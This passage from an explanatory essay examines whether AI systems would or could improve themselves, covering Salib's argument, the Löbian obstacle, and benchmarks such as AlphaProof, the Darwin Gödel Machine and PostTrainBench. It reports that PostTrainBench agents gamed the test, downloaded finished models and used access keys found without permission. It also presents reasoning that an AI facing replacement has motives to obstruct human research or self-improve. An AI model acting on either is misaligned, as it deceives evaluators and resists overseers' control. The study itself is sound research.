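| Recognising, improving, aligning | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognising, aligning, improving | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Aligning first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

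Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities should usually arrive first. Recognising the risk requires an AI to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Deliberately improving itself requires this knowledge and an advanced grasp of machine learning. Aligning a more capable successor is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is also aligned.

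As further evidence, he noted that in May 2024 most people could follow the argument about risk, but few could improve on the best AI systems and nobody had solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain the argument but did not yet seem very good at machine learning research. Salib predicted that progress would level off for a time once AIs reached roughly human ability, at least if the choice were left to the AIs.

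He is less worried than the table suggests about the orders in which aligning comes before improving. Those orders would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they would probably solve alignment soon too.

### Three ways round the argument

One way is that the system never acts on the risk. GPT-4 explained the argument when someone asked, but a system that can state a danger may still not consider it when its task is to raise a test score and its scaffold offers a command that starts a training run. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which an AI proposes a change to its own code, prompts or weights and an automated check accepts or rejects it. The people who set this up have already decided they want improvement, and no step requires the AI to consider its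 future goals. Salib discusses one such case, in which people improve AI using narrow systems that have no awareness of their own goals. He calls it a serious danger, but not self-improvement in his sense.

Another is that the system finds a good enough solution to the alignment problem. Suppose it has a 40% chance of reaching its goal as it is, a 90% chance if it builds a successor that shares the goal, and no chance if the successor doesn't share it. If $q$ is the probability that the successor shares the goal, improving is the better bet when

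$$0.9\,q > 0.4, \qquad\text{that is, when } q > 0.44.$$

Suppose the system expects its developers to replace it soon, so its chance without improving itself is only 10%. It should then improve itself whenever $q$ is above 0.11. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models when better ones appear, and treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. It is also a reason for them to gamble on a successor they can't fully align.

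For some tasks, the improved copy's goals may not matter much. If the system needs only a proof that the checker accepts, it can let the copy work, check the answer, and then delete the copy. This is safe only if the copy can do nothing else in the meantime.

The system can also avoid the problem by changing only its tools. Salib's argument applies most clearly to new training. He also considers an AI that makes exact copies of itself, which might still compete if each copy's goals refer to itself, and one that only gets faster hardware. He thinks faster hardware is fairly low in risk, although running much faster might change the AI's priorities too. Writing a search program changes even less, because the weights stay the same and the program has no goals of its own. A system that shared Salib's worry could refuse to retrain itself and still solve the mathematician's problem by writing such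 a program.

### Why a successor is hard to trust

An AI might try to remove the risk by proving that its successor is safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve others in turn, so that the design and its goals repeat like tiles. The most straightforward way to formalise this runs into a logical problem they call the Löbian obstacle.

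*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy version of the problem in which a program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those accept, and so on.

X could win by saying yes to chocolate and rejecting every successor, but then it could never improve. Suppose instead that X accepts a successor exactly when the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that the successor is a winner, and that X can look up which statements the axioms prove. X then has to reject an exact copy of itself, even though this rule seems as careful as possible.

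To see why, let $\Box P$ mean that the axioms prove $P$, and let $W(Y)$ mean that Y is a winner. A proof that the copy is a winner has to show that the copy accepts only winners:

$$\Box W(Y) \rightarrow W(Y) \quad \text{for every } Y.$$

Now let Y be a program that says no to chocolate. The axioms prove that Y is not a winner. Together with the line above, this would let them prove that Y can't be proved a winner from these axioms. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, including that Y is a winner, so the axioms would have proved their own consistency. Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't do that, so X can't have a proof that its copy is a winner.

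Löb's theorem generalises the point by showing that the axioms prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ only for statements $P$ that they already prove. In Moore's logic, an agent could rely on the principle that whatever it knows is true, but an agent whose knowledge consists of what it can prove can't prove that principle about itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that such an agent can't affirm that its reasoning is sound even before the modification. It can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline, and the same paper describes them as clever but nonstandard.

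Later work avoids the obstacle by requiring less of agents or by having them reason differently. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), agents don't always know whether they know something. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof, so that people can still prove chosen properties of the whole system. The obstacle is much less serious for an agent that doesn't demand a general proof that its successor's reasoning is sound. Language models don't choose their outputs by proving theorems, so we can't use the obstacle to predict what they will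 do.

Trust is even harder when the successor is much more intelligent than the original. Fallenstein and Soares investigate this case in *Vingean Reflection*. The original can't work out in advance every decision the successor will make, because if it could, it would have little need for the successor.

Testing the successor also has limits. Moser and colleagues prove that no automated check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. They construct a candidate program that runs the check on itself, then performs well if the check rejects it and badly if the check accepts it, so either decision is wrong. They acknowledge that this is close to a classical result in the theory of computation, and it concerns checks that must work for every possible program. Even so, it implies that a system that never accepts a bad successor will have to reject some good ones.

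A more practical check runs a limited number of candidates for a limited time. Moser and colleagues show that such a check can always find an improvement, defined as a better score within those limits, if one is on the list. But they also construct a series of updates in which each update raises that score and lowers true performance. A successor that does better on each round of practice problems could likewise be getting worse at what its predecessor cared about.

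### Wanting the proof without wanting to retrain

Someone who wants to be in another city by evening may be able to get there by stealing a car, but decide not to because they also want other things. Similarly, a system might want a proof and be able to get one by retraining, but decline because the retrained copy might not share its other goals.

"It could solve the problem if it wanted to" is therefore ambiguous. If the system wanted to retrain, it would start the training and might get the proof. But it could want the proof without being willing to retrain, in which case it might keep trying with its present weights and fail.

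A system that is reluctant to retrain may still be able to do so. A nearer deadline or the prospect of replacement might induce it to retrain, whereas nothing could induce Larry to take a red candy. The chance that the system produces a proof this way is the chance that it starts the plan multiplied by the chance that the plan then works. If those chances are 10% and 34%, the chance of a proof is 3.4%. If the mathematician starts the training run instead, the system's reluctance matters only if the system can refuse to take part or spoil the work.

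## How well the indirect routes work, from thinking longer to training a successor

The chances of success in the mathematician's case, such as the 34% for a chain of three stages, were invented. Researchers have tried several real routes and measured the results of some. Some routes give the unchanged system more time, others add a program or a new scaffold, and the most thorough produce new weights. People supplied something in every experiment, and the more they supplied, the less of the result we can credit to the system.

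### Searching for longer

Letting a system work for longer doesn't change the system, so it is hardly an indirect route. But it is the natural baseline, because there is little point in retraining a model to solve a problem it would solve by searching for another day.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures what AI systems can solve on a fixed budget. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, catalogues the problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. From the 652 that were still open, he chose the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The checker runs separately from the system, so the system can't tamper with it.

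Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran five models in the same scaffold. Each model could run code, keep notes, delegate work to subagents and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, settled none.

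Astra nearly had a third success, a disproof of problem 1 that cost $405. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. As a result, the failed attempts spent $545 to $572 each instead of $300. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and excluded the disproof because it had exceeded $300. They concede that this correction is imperfect, because Astra could see the incorrect budget and may have paced itself by it. Under a capability claim bounded by cost, the disproof counts as a success only if the limit is at least $405.

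Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, less systematically, using larger budgets and varied scaffolds. Counting every attempt, Astra settled five of the 68:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These five took over $220,000 of computing, or more than $44,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom estimated the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000 under the original budget. The extra spending produced more solutions, but at a much higher cost each, although some of the money went on repeating problems that Astra had already solved.

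Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other 63 conjectures, about three for each, and all failed. Three failures are weak evidence about any one conjecture, because if Astra had a one-in-three chance per attempt, it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. But if it had that chance on all 56, 172 straight failures would be practically impossible. Most of these conjectures must have been well beyond its ability at those budgets.

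The unsolved problems may not have been as far beyond the system's mathematical ability as its score suggests. A system that found a correct proof but lacked the budget to translate it into Lean would score nothing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier OpenAI result on another Erdős problem. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the paper could cite.

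A better model soon did more than a bigger budget had. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), reports that a single internal model produced the collection, mostly from one prompt, after trying about 4,000 problems. It used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. That average seems to leave out the failures, so we can't compare it with Epoch's $10,000. OpenAI got these proofs by building a new model, and nothing in this account suggests that an older model had improved itself.

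### Writing a program

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, although the method stays the same.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They gave the models no tools and asked for a complete list of moves. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 or 255 moves, and soon fell to near zero. Putting the algorithm in the prompt, so that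 the models only had to follow it, made no real difference. As the puzzles approached the point of collapse, the models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of room for more.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) asked several models to write a program that would print the solution to a 15-disk puzzle, instead of listing every move. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Listing all 32,767 moves would take about 328,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten per move, more than five times the limit in the Apple experiments. Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

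The two sides also disagree about why the lists went wrong. Lawsen argues that the models understood the solution but stopped early because it was too long, and points to a replication in which the models wrote that they were stopping for this reason. This doesn't fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues describe in a revised version of their paper. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before length could be a problem. Lawsen was right that some larger versions of another puzzle had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed those versions, and note that the models already failed at a solvable version that takes 11 moves.

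A simpler explanation is that small errors add up. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports the same collapse on a Tower of Hanoi with scrambled labels, which rules out memorised solutions, and finds that the results fit a model of accumulating random errors. Wang and colleagues call this the Multiplicative Barrier. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 31 moves about 73% of the time and 255 moves about 8% of the time. It would complete the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks about once in 30,000 tries. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because in the Apple tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed within 50 with twelve.

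If accumulated errors are the main problem, writing a program is a good solution. The model has to get a few lines right once, and the computer then makes every move correctly. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tests this more directly than Lawsen did, by giving two leading models the same circuit puzzles with and without a tool for running code. Without the tool, their accuracy at each step fell as the puzzles required more steps. With it, both models solved all ten of the shallow puzzles, and their accuracy at each step stayed much steadier on the deeper ones.

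People can also deal with the errors by building a scaffold around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, over a million moves, without a mistake. It asks for one move at a time, discards responses that show warning signs, and repeats each question until one answer is $k$ votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability $p$, the votes are independent and all the wrong votes agree, then the chance that the right move wins is

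$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and a lead of three votes, this gives about one error in a million moves, and so about a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle. A lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99%. But the scaffold has to query the model several million times, whereas Lawsen's models wrote a program in under 5,000 tokens.

Neither result is much evidence of whether models can invent the tools they need. Shojaee and colleagues point out that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so a model may only have to recall one. In Lawsen's test, a person also chose the route by asking for a program. The models could clearly write the program directly, but the test didn't measure whether they would have thought to do so after failing to list the moves.

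Shojaee and colleagues still reject the program as an answer to their question. They compare using it to using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can find it. This standard is reasonable for a study of reasoning, but someone who only wants the disks moved would accept the program.

### Rewriting the scaffold

People routinely improve a system by writing a better scaffold for its model. First Proof (2026), a foundation that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems, and thirty experts graded the solutions. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888. The two extra problems cost about $900 each, compared with about $5 for each of the seven Astra solved alone.

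In the foundation's previous round, the ProofCouncil scaffold solved seven problems for $3,200. An OpenAI model alone has since matched that score at about one ninetieth of the cost, although on different problems. More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier test on open conjectures in which subagents and the library of papers made no difference to accuracy.

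The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) is an attempt to have the system rewrite its own code. It starts from a coding *agent*, a model with a scaffold for programming. Changing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at improving itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build a Gödel machine before capable language-model agents appeared, and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests in place of proofs. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, which arises only for agents that require proof, but it gives up the guarantee that each change is an improvement.

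The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents. In each round, a fixed program selects some of them as parents. Each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent, which the program either adds to the archive or discards. Earlier agents stay in the archive because a mediocre agent sometimes leads to a good one several changes later.

Much of the system's strength may come from this selection. Suppose only one change in twenty improves an agent. An agent that made a single change and kept it would probably gain nothing and might get worse. But among 50 changes, there is a 92% chance that at least one helps, since $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$, and a good test can find it. The ability to improve then belongs to the agents, the archive and the tests together, and a single agent on its own would have much less of it.

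It is also unclear which agents make the best parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its *clade*, the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40% of a set of tasks and its best descendant solves 42%, while agent B solves 30% and its best descendant solves 55%. A has more direct ability, so a test of the two agents alone would rank it first, but B is the more promising parent.

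The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the program that maintained the archive and selected the parents, which its designers had written and fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, however, credits Hyperagents and Gödel Agent with making the modification procedure editable too, and reports gains across several domains. Another system in the survey, Live-SWE-Agent, writes new tools for itself while working on a software problem. This is closer to what people usually mean when they say an AI could build what it needs, because it happens during the task that needs the tools.

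### Retraining for one problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest real counterpart to the mathematician's model. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its network, which has three billion weights, suggests the next step of a Lean proof and estimates how hard the rest will be. A search program uses these suggestions to explore possible proofs.

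The network learned mostly by *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. DeepMind had another model translate about a million problems into about 80 million formal versions in Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these, Lean checked the results, and training made the successful steps more likely. This took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day).

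When even a long search fails on a new problem, AlphaProof can retrain on that problem. A language model writes a large number of variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof works on these variants in the same way as in its main training, and its weights gradually adapt to the original problem. Hubert and colleagues tested both search and retraining on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, leaving out geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates:

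| Method | Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Retraining | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Retraining | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Retraining clearly works, but the table doesn't show that it works better than more search. The longest retraining used a thousand times as much computing as the longest search. Between two minutes and twelve hours, each tenfold increase in search added about 4.1 percentage points on the Olympiad problems and 4.5 on the Putnam problems. If that trend continued for another thousandfold increase, search alone would solve about 56% of the Olympiad problems and 53% of the Putnam problems, only two or three points below retraining.

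This extrapolates a long way from two points, and the returns to search might well have diminished, which would make retraining look better. Hubert and colleagues say that retraining often finds solutions that more search can't. A comparison using equal amounts of computing would show how much of the gain comes from changing the weights and how much from the extra computing. Anyone deciding whether to limit a system's computing or its access to its own weights would need that information.

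At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Each took two to three days of retraining. Together with a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. Even with retraining, it solved only 20.3% of past Olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 72.6% in algebra. Success in one area was a poor guide to how well retraining would work in another.

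People did much of the work around AlphaProof. Experts translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. Four of the five problems required finding an answer before proving it, so DeepMind used another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to generate hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones. DeepMind's researchers also designed the retraining procedure, which resembles the standing instruction we imagined for the mathematician's model, to retrain after a thousand failures. The whole system can carry out the retraining, but the network had no part in choosing that method.

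*Self-adapting* models do more of this work themselves. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material. Given a new input, such as a passage to learn, the model produces a *self-edit*, which may restate the information, set the size of the training steps or call on tools that produce more data. Fine-tuning on the self-edit then changes the weights permanently.

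There are two loops, one inside the other. If $D$ is the training data in the self-edit, $H$ is the settings and $U$ is the procedure that updates the weights, the inner loop computes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = U(\theta;\ D, H).$$

The outer loop tests the model with weights $\theta_{\text{new}}$ on the task and uses its score as the reward for the self-edit. Over many rounds, the model learns to write self-edits that improve its performance more. In Aristotle's terms, this trains the model's ability to learn as well as its ability to perform.

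A self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that in both the original work and its own follow-up, the model chooses only the data and the settings, while people choose the update procedure $U$. The outer loop also needs a way to score the updated model, so it suits tasks where people already have a good test. Zweiger and colleagues tried the method on learning new facts and on generalising from a few examples, and they call the results a promising step.

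### Training another model

A system can also train a different model. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can do *post-training*, the phase that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. The agent gets a base model that has not been post-trained, a test on which to raise its score, and ten hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. It has to find data, choose a training method, run the training and decide what to try next.

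Four base models and seven tests, which include mathematics, programming and medical questions, make 28 combinations. The best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, while the companies' official assistants scored 51.1%. The companies could presumably spend far more than ten hours on one chip, but they had to make assistants for general use, while the agents could aim at a single test. In a few cases, that focus was enough for the agents' models to score higher. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought the small model Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, ahead of the official version.

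Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading the finished official assistant instead of training one, or using access keys they had found, without permission, to generate data with other models. Downloading a finished model doesn't show that an agent can train one, even if it is an efficient way to have a high-scoring model by the end of the day. The agents that used the keys got outside help that the rules did not allow.

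Even honest successes on this benchmark fall short of self-improvement. The agents ran on the strongest models available, while the models they trained had at most about four billion weights. Training them neither improved the agent nor produced a model that could replace it. In Drexler's comparison, PostTrainBench measured the agent's ability as a coach. An agent that coaches small models well might be able to train its own successor, but it would need far more computing power, and methods that work on a small model may not work on a large one.

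Work after September 2026 has mostly aimed to make the agents better at training models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) repeats the 28 combinations with newer agents, including ones that run GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and with scaffolds built for post-training. It also compares several scaffolds running the same model, GLM-5.2, so that differences in results come from the scaffold. One of them, AutoTrainess, divides the job into planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. According to *TrainExplorer*, this structure draws on human expertise in training models. When such a scaffold raises an agent's score, part of the improvement comes from that expertise.

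*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) tries to put the skill into the weights instead. It generates many post-training tasks, records how agents carry them out, and uses the records to train a model. A model trained this way would need less of a scaffold, and any copy of its weights would have the skill too. This comes closer to Good's premise, which requires only that a machine be skilled enough at designing machines, though people still set up the training that gives it that skill.

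### Who did the improving

A system that rewrites its code and a system that people rewrite may end up with the same score. To tell the two apart, we have to ask who made the decisions that led to the gain:

| Experiment | What changed | The system's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski and Bloom | Nothing | Searching for proofs | Scaffold, checker and budget |
| ProofCouncil | The scaffold | Answering within it | Designing the scaffold |
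| Lawsen | A program was added | Writing the program | Asking for one |
| *Darwin Godel Machine* | The agent's code | Choosing and writing the changes | Procedure for selecting agents |
| Hubert and colleagues | The weights | Solving the practice problems | Training procedure and choice to retrain |
| Zweiger and colleagues | The weights | Writing its own training data | Update procedure |
| *PostTrainBench* | Another model's weights | Finding data and running the training | Base model, test and chip |

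The Darwin Gödel Machine and the self-adapting models are the clearest cases of self-improvement, because each system chooses what to change about itself, though within a procedure that people set. AlphaProof improves through its own practice, but people decided how it practises. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's later model are examples of people improving a system, while in PostTrainBench one system improves another.

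However, this division of credit can change even if the system's skill doesn't. DeepMind's researchers had to invent AlphaProof's retraining procedure, but it is now a program that can run on one problem after another. A new system given such a program and enough chips can retrain itself without the researchers. Their contribution counts as outside help while they are writing the program, but later claims about what the system can do should count the program as one of the system's own means.

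## From a written plan to a result in the world

AlphaProof and the coding agents worked entirely inside computers, where a program could check each result and a failed attempt wasted only computing time. When a language model writes a plan for making a new chemical compound and an automated laboratory carries it out, the plan has to work outside the computer. Whether the model can make the compound this way depends on four things.

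The steps in a written procedure for making a compound have to be correct, so that following them exactly would produce the compound. The laboratory has to be able to perform them, since a step that calls for 900 degrees is useless if the furnace only reaches 600. If a filter clogs halfway through, someone or something has to notice and fix it. And some of what an experienced chemist knows, such as how a mixture looks when it is ready, may be hard to put into words, so the written procedure will probably leave it out.

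An expert can judge whether the steps are correct by reading them. The other requirements also depend on who or what carries out the plan, so the same procedure may work in one laboratory and fail in another.

### When the plan is already correct

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can follow a plan it is given. The prompt contained a dictionary pairing common English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one or more of these words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The list of words was the plan, and the dictionary supplied all the facts, so a wrong total meant the model had made a mistake in execution.

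In one experiment, the models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any working. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn.

Some decline is inevitable, because errors accumulate as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number of steps a model can complete with an overall success rate of $s$ is about

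$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step plan, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has the same chance with 693 steps. An improvement that barely shows on a short test can therefore let a model complete a plan ten times as long.

But the models' accuracy at each step also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues gave the models made-up records of their earlier answers, varying the share of errors, and measured their accuracy at turn 100. When the record was entirely correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it happens because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of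 mistakes is likely to continue with another.

Letting the model reason before answering solved this problem, but using a larger model did not. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

Sinha and colleagues then gave leading reasoning models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below uses the formula to work out the error rate that each length implies:

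| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 steps | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 steps |

GPT-5 could follow a plan five times as long as Claude-4 Sonnet could, although their implied accuracy per step differed by less than 0.05 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced both.

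The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues point out that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real-world tasks. Their scoring also gives no credit to a model that makes a mistake and later corrects it. A few lines of code could add up the list perfectly, just as Lawsen's models solved the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program. That solution works when a computer can perform every step, but a robot with perfect instructions can still drop a cup.

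### Steps the robot can perform

If someone spills a drink and asks for help, a language model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that can't operate one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this with a method called SayCan, which they tested on a one-armed kitchen robot at Google.

The robot had a fixed list of trained skills, such as finding a sponge or picking one up. For each skill, the language model PaLM estimated how likely it was to be a useful next step. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at that skill in its current situation. The robot used the skill with the highest score, where

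$$\text{score} = P(\text{useful next step}) \times P(\text{robot succeeds now}),$$

and then repeated the process until the model judged the task complete. Suppose somebody asks for a sponge and there isn't one in view. PaLM might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" only 0.3. If the robot's chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9, the scores are 0.03 and 0.27, so it looks for a sponge first. Roboticists call the second probability an affordance, a narrower use of the word than Sharkey and colleagues'.

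Ahn and colleagues had people judge separately whether the robot chose a correct series of skills and whether it completed the task:

| Test | Correct plan | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 101 instructions, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| 101 instructions, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| 21 instructions involving drawers | 100% | 33% |

The robot had learned its skills in the mock kitchen. In the real kitchen its plans were almost as good, but the share of tasks it completed fell by 14 percentage points. On tasks involving the drawers, every plan was correct, but two-thirds of the attempts failed. Removing the second network reduced the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen from 84% to 67%. When Ahn and colleagues instead removed the language model and gave whole instructions directly to the network that controlled the arm, the robot completed none of them.

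Models have improved greatly since PaLM, but carrying out a plan is still often harder than making one. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) measured the difference for GPT-6 Astra in 210 simulated episodes. In one version, Astra chose an object and its path, and the simulator moved the object without the robot's arm. Astra did considerably better this way than when it had to use the arm. A scaffold called Auriga, which lets the model inspect a planned movement before making it, recovered 68.3% of the success lost when using the arm.

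In a test reported in *LogLook* (2026), a simulated robot succeeded in inserting a peg in only 9 of 50 episodes, even when the simulator supplied the correct intermediate goals. A better planner could have helped little, because the plan was already correct.

Results also depend on which commands the robot accepts. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), leading models succeeded 20.0% of the time when they controlled a robot's joints directly. The models also did 18.3 percentage points better when they specified a position for the robot to reach than when they specified its movement frame by frame. Knowing that a model is connected to a robot is therefore not enough to establish what the system can do. The type of robot matters too. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports success rates of 18% to 35% for three leading models with fixed arms and at most 20% with an arm on a moving base. All three models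 failed every task in the paper's main test.

### Noticing that something has gone wrong

A robot can fail even at a task that needs no manual skill if the system controlling it doesn't detect that its plan no longer fits the situation. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a small wheeled robot that only had to find some butter and deliver it on a tray. The model controlled the robot by choosing from simple commands, such as driving to a point on a map, taking a photograph or sending a message. Each model attempted five separate tasks and one complete errand, five times each.

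Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, succeeding in 12 of 30 attempts (40%). Three people who controlled the robot with the same commands, without knowing the building or the tasks in advance, averaged 95%.

In one task, the person expecting the butter had moved from the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and ask where they were. Humans succeeded in every attempt, and the models never did. In another task, the robot had to wait for confirmation that the person had taken the butter. The models did this in 10% of attempts and humans in 67%. Grok 4 was back on its charging dock six seconds after announcing a delivery.

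Attempts to gather more information sometimes made matters worse. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot to get a better view of some packages, lost track of which way it was facing and gave up. Another time, a model moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and drove it off the edge. The plan to warn people was sensible, but carrying it out safely required finer control than the model had.

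In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with little robotics experience worked in two teams of four to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, the company's model. That team completed seven of eight tasks, while the other completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its greatest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot, where the other team made so little progress that the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team wrote a program that could fetch the ball without human control.

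The team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot before it hit anything. The robot had followed its instructions exactly. A program that checked the distance ahead while the robot walked could have stopped it.

When the employees took part in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of them with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete four tasks that had taken the human teams 181 and 361 minutes. The comparison has only two human teams and three trials of the model, and Anthropic was testing its own product,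 but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough. People using a handheld controller learned to see when the ball was off course and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably do the same with more time and a better scaffold, but they haven't shown this.

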